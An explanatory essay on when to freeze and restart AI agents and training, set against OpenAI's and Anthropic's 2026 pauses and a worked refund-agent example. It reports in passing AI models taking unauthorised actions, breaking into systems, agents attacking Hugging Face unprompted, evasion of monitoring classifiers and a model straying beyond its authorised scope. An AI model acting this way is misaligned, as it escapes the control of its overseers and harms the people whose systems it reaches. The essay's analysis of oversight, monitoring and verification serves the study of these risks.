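Anthropic restarted this work while it was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. Restarting at that point is defensible for a sandboxed test, since a sealed sandbox should contain a model whatever causes its behavior. It would be harder to defend for an agent with access to customers' money.

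Training resumed more slowly. Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier, modified so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. On 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again, but some high-risk environments were waiting for a person to review them and others for an updated classifier.

The support company could begin with 12 of its 40 frozen businesses and leave the rest to the clerks. In a month, those 12 would issue about 3,000 refunds and have about 600 timeouts, as many as in the replays. The company should also compare the provider's payments with its own orders every day.

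Before it turns anything back on, it should write down what will turn refunds off again:

- The agent pays twice on any order. One case is enough, because the repair was supposed to make this impossible.
- The daily comparison doesn't run.
- Someone changes the connector, the agent's model or the tool server's handling of repeats. Refunds stay off until the engineers have repeated the replays.

If a double refund occurs, the new freeze should cover more than the 40 businesses. The company thought it understood the cause and was wrong, so it no longer has good reason to believe the other connectors are safe.

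### Ending on a date or on evidence

The freezes at OpenAI and Anthropic ended, or will end, in different ways.

| What the company froze | How long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardening of research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
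| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month from April | A rebuilt system, and a repair for each flagged environment |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier, and for some a manual review |
| Anthropic: live internet access in internal evaluations | From 9 October, with no end date | Confirmation that monitoring reliably catches the behaviour |

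OpenAI hasn't said whether it chose the length of its two-week freeze beforehand or the work took that long. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training environments to give itself time to introduce real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

Lifting most of these freezes therefore depended on finishing work. That is a better condition than a date but a weaker one than a measured result, because a company can install a monitor on schedule and later find that it misses a quarter of what it should catch. Only the October cut-off depends explicitly on how well the monitoring performs, and the evidence needed to end it depends on what catch rate Anthropic accepts as "reliably". Anthropic could restore access after ten independent cases if it required a rate of 74%, but would need at least 59 for a rate of 95%.

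Everyone can plan around a fixed date for lifting a freeze, and nobody can bring it forward by choosing easier tests. A fixed wait is also useful when mistakes take time to surface, or when people need time to examine something new, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next one. But an agent frozen for paying refunds twice issues no refunds during the freeze, so two weeks without a duplicate are no evidence that the problem is fixed. If the company learns nothing during the wait, it will restart the same agent it froze.

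A freeze that ends only when there is enough evidence can drag on for bad reasons. The engineers may move to other projects, or the criteria may be impractical to meet, like the 37,500 clean deletions that would take the support company almost 19 months. The company should therefore set a date to decide, and refunds should stay off if nobody does. On that date, it can lift the freeze if the agent has met the criteria, extend it, or drop the capability.

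The company may also find that a criterion was badly chosen. For example, the 600 replays might include 50 in which the test connector itself crashed. The company can change the criterion, but someone outside the team should approve the change. The engineers should then run new replays, because removing those 50 after seeing the results would let them choose their own pass mark.

### Who checks that the criteria have been met

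In all these cases, the company that wanted to resume work also judged whether it could. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research organisation, has called for outside verification. Developers have given outsiders some access, though mostly to investigate what went wrong.

METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack, and METR has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins independently. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR's proposed investigation method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. This could show whether a company has found the right cause, but investigators would also need to test the repaired system to show that the repair works. For example, METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the vulnerabilities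 they found in its internal system.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. These evaluators could in principle see the exit criteria before the tests and watch the tests as they happen. Anthropic's first is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, so an evaluator who says a freeze should continue may be delaying a product that their own colleagues sell. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

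METR's six-person team at Anthropic has access similar to an employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped other developers would copy it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, also welcomed it but thought "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and to find real problems only in the areas it had time to reach.

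Krell's objection is weaker for a single freeze than for a whole company. Six people can't read everything Anthropic produces, but they could check one restart if they had the criteria, the results of every attempt, including the failures, and permission to run their own attacks. Tom's Guide notes that developers still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish. An evaluator who sees only the final, successful test can't tell how many attempts failed before it.

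The 40 businesses that use the support company's faulty connector have an easier job, since each can compare its own bank statement with its orders. The company could also give them a test account in which every refund times out, so they can try to make the agent pay twice before agreeing to turn refunds back on.

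## Weighing delay against harm

Every day the support company spends on these checks, clerks do work the agent could have done. The company can estimate what that delay costs and compare it with the harm the delay prevents. For refunds, a fast release is the better choice more often than a cautious engineer might expect.

### Counting both costs

The number of harmful actions an agent takes before someone stops it is roughly

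E = p × a × t,

where p is the share of its actions that are wrong, a is the number of actions it takes per day, and t is the number of days until the stop.

At full release, the refund agent issues about 3,333 refunds a day. If one in 1,000 is wrong and nobody steps in for ten days, the expected number of wrong refunds, E, is 0.001 × 3,333 × 10, or about 33. A canary handling 1% of refunds would produce about 0.3 over the same period. At $200 each, the expected losses are about $6,700 at full release and $67 in the canary.

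During the canary, the company also has to pay clerks to handle the other 99% of refunds. At $4 each, 99,000 refunds cost $396,000 a month. On these figures, the company would spend $132,000 over the ten days to prevent $6,600 of losses.

A company runs a canary because it isn't sure of its agent's error rate, which may be much higher than the tests suggested or may rise later.

Suppose the payment provider changes its software, and for one day one refund in 20 is wrong. At full release, the agent would send about 167 wrong refunds that day, costing the businesses about $33,000. The canary would send one or two. Holding back 99% of the refunds costs $13,200 a day, so the canary is much cheaper on that day, when the error rate is above the break-even rate of 1 in 50. But the company can't know beforehand which day will be bad, so it has to pay for the canary on ordinary days too.

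| What happens over ten days | Extra loss at full release | Cost of holding back 99% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund in 1,000 is wrong throughout | $6,600 | $132,000 | Full release |
| One refund in 20 is wrong for one day, and one in 1,000 otherwise | $39,000 | $132,000 | Full release |
| One refund in 20 is wrong throughout | $330,000 | $132,000 | Canary |
| One refund in 1,000 is wrong, and the company counts each dollar lost as $20 | $132,000 | $132,000 | Equal |

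The better choice can change depending on how long a fault goes unnoticed. The canary becomes cheaper only if the 1-in-20 fault lasts at least about four of the ten days. If the company learns of the fault only when the accountants reconcile the month's records, the agent will have sent 5,000 wrong refunds and cost the businesses $1 million. A company that compares refunds with orders every day can therefore justify releasing faster than one that waits for its accountants.

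The chance of a serious fault also matters. A two-week canary costs about $185,000. If it would catch a 1-in-20 fault that would otherwise run for a month, it is worth the money when the chance of such a fault is above about 19%. A chance that high might be realistic for a new model with a new payment connector, but probably not for one reworded sentence in the prompt.

The last row of the table is about fairness, because the businesses bear the losses. The company's refund limit is 20 times stricter than break-even, which amounts to counting each dollar a business loses as $20. With that weighting, the first row becomes a tie, and a single bad day is enough to justify the canary. A business that shares in the savings might reasonably accept a lower weighting.

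At the normal error rate of 1 in 12,500, ten days of full release would bring an expected 0.05 wrong deletions. At $50,000 each, that is an average loss of about $2,700, which is about what it costs to hold back 99% of deletions for the same period. If the rate rose to 1 in 20, one day of full release would bring about three wrong deletions and a loss of $167,000, more than the company would save on deletions in 20 months.

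Deletions should therefore stay behind a clerk's approval, whatever the company decides about refunds.

### Costs missing from the sum

A freeze has other drawbacks that are harder to measure. One is that unreleased changes accumulate while engineers keep working. Suppose they finish one change a week for 12 weeks, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a fault. If they had released the changes one at a time, they could usually have traced a new fault to the latest change. If they release all 12 when the freeze ends, there is a 46% chance of at least one fault, and the possible causes include 12 changes and 66 pairs of changes that might have interacted. The company can avoid this by first restoring the repaired agent with nothing else altered, then adding the other changes one at a time, but this makes everything in the queue wait longer.

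Staff may also look for another tool. A clerk with 80 complaints waiting might paste them into a chatbot on a personal account, or give a browser agent the login for the payment system. Those refunds wouldn't go through the tool server, and the off switch wouldn't stop them. If clerks put 5% of the held-back refunds through such a tool and it got one in 50 wrong, it would make 99 mistakes a month, as many as the approved agent would have made handling all the held-back refunds. During a freeze, the company should therefore hire enough temporary clerks and keep the agent's drafts available.

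Delaying full release also limits what the company learns. A fault that affects one refund in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a month of the 1% canary, but would appear about ten times in a month at full release. Shadow runs can provide only some of the missing information.

Finally, the company's calculation leaves out other people who wait, such as a shopper who gets her money after three days instead of one minute. The wait can matter more with the most advanced models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman mention help with finding treatments and defending against cyber attacks as reasons to keep building smarter AI. If a hospital's security team can't use a model to find flaws in its systems, an attacker with a different model may find them first.

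But releasing the model to everyone would help attackers too. Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos gives vetted defenders looser safeguards than the public gets, which makes the delay less harmful without ending the hold. The support company could do something similar by restoring refunds first for businesses with long queues and simple orders.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Clerks can do the refund agent's work while it waits, but an AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers and influence to a rival whose model may be less safe.

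At first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, took little account of this. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

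Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason against committing to pause unilaterally. If one developer pauses to add safeguards and the others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that paused also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

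Anthropic (2026) also admitted, in its announcement of the new version, that its thresholds had been less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended, so a company that waits for this kind of evidence may get a good answer about a model that is no longer in use.

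A single company also could not provide some of the protections on its own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that keeping a model's weights safe from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some further commitments depend on confidence that rivals are doing the same. The company also publishes nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic has revised the policy three times since, most recently in May.

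In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the case against a careful developer stopping alone. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when that developer builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

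The argument depends on the gap between 80% and 60%, and each developer estimates that gap for itself. If every developer believes it is the careful one, they all keep going, including those that are wrong. The argument is also about stopping altogether, and a delay of a few weeks gives competitors much less of a lead. Anthropic did pause several kinds of work in 2026, after dropping its promise to do so.

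### What Anthropic slowed in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced three measures that slow the company's own work.

The first pause to affect customers was in the general release of new frontier models, and it will last until Anthropic's classifiers are better at catching misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that some launches slipped as a result. Customers still had recent models, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

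Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wants to use those six or more weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects will continue during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

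The third measure is a 14-day wait, in effect a capability hold with a fixed end date. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he also thinks AI has reached such a dangerous stage that developers need to slow down enough to steer it.

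*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that two developments had persuaded Amodei by September: AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes his warning that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" within six to twelve months.

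If the damage were $200 billion, a delay that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth $2 billion on average. But nobody has measured how much six weeks of security work would lower that probability, so Anthropic has to guess at the most important number. For refunds, by contrast, the support company knows the cost of delay and can estimate the error rate.

### Is 14 days long enough?

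Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that developers will lose control of AI after six more generations. Six waits would postpone that point by 84 days. He considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits.

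The delay is short relative to the development cycle, which supports his argument. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and by less if researchers keep working with the previous model. People get the same two weeks however much the model has changed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

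Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Over Häggström's six generations, that would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

In his calculation, Amodei counts a wait only as extra time before a disaster. A wait could also prevent a disaster if people used it to find a dangerous fault in the new model and then kept the model out of research for longer. Anthropic would need to decide beforehand which tests to run in the two weeks and which results would extend the hold. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer, which allows for an extension but is much weaker than a written condition.

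In his moral argument, Häggström also assumes that a company can delay the outcome by stopping on its own. Anthropic denied this in its February argument. If rivals would reach the same point a month later with weaker safeguards, a unilateral stop would delay the outcome by a month and make it worse. But if a stop would alarm governments enough to restrain everyone, the delay might last years. Häggström supports this second view, which its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Neither side can test its prediction unless a leading developer stops.

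### Rivals that keep going

Others object that Anthropic is slowing down while its competitors are not. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile roundup of reactions, points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and that China might not accept a speed limit. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

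thezvi disagrees about how much this should limit a slowdown. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the US lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests and that the US has other ways to protect it. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. The answer would help, because Amodei's three reasons lead to different policies. If China is the real obstacle, an agreement that included China would remove it. If the benefits of AI are the reason to continue, Amodei should oppose even a pause that everyone observes.

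Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic lost by delaying, or even confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. But the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

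Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but that doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing, because investors had known about the delay for a month and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic wants credit for that sacrifice, which is a reason to treat its estimate with caution, but four months is a long time in a race as close as the one Amodei describes.

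### OpenAI asks for shared limits

In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's 11-day pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They don't give a figure for the cost.

One proposal is for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

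To measure ability, they suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, which the company calculates on its own internal code.

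OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, which a perplexity score wouldn't have revealed. For agents with write access, a limit on ability would therefore need a separate test of behaviour, however well developers measured ability.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists what Altman and Brockman leave open: where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, and what would happen to one that didn't. Without someone to check, a careful developer still wouldn't know what its rivals were doing, so an agreement wouldn't solve the problem Altman and Brockman complain about. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and government regulators to be able to block the training or release of those that cross a threshold without adequate safeguards.

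### What outside rules add

A rule that binds every developer removes most of the competitive disadvantage of a delay, because rivals have to wait too. Patients and hospital security teams still wait, so regulators would have to weigh the harm this does them when deciding how long a hold should last.

The European Union already has some of this power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. The Commission could therefore extend a hold that a company wanted to lift, or start one that the company had decided against. But the power concerns a model's availability on the European market, so it is less suited to dangers that arise while only the developer's staff are using the model.

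The US state of Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor could answer some of Tech Trenches' questions by checking when training was due to start, when it started, and whether anyone used a new model for forbidden research during the 14 days. An audit months later can't stop a harmful action, but it may discourage a company from claiming a pause that didn't happen. Developers may also release several more generations of models before the first audits.

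The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and several other companies signed in September, is voluntary. Scripps News describes it as a commitment by companies to police their own models. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The accord makes it easier to criticise a company that breaks its promises, but a company that thinks rivals are about to overtake it can still break them.

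Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in the US Congress before Amodei's essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. None of the break-ins of 2026 is known to have caused harm on that scale. A regulator with this power might be able to stop a catastrophe, but it could not act on the smaller failures that could give warning of one.

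Some critics fear that strict rules would protect the largest companies. A developer that has just raised $81 billion from investors can pay for government tests and withstand a 90-day wait far more easily than a newcomer can. Amodei's proposal would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so small companies would be exempt until they approach it. thezvi has the opposite worry, that companies will easily satisfy a requirement for risk reports without becoming safer. He wants Anthropic to explain what would give the tests and audits "teeth".

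Liability can also change a company's decision. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety laws. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and it can't be enough for the largest risks, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage.

It could work well for refunds. The support company could promise in its contracts to repay every wrong refund. At full release, this would cost about $20,000 a month at the error rate the company accepts. A 1-in-20 fault that ran for a month would cost $1 million, so the company would have its own financial reason to catch such a fault early.
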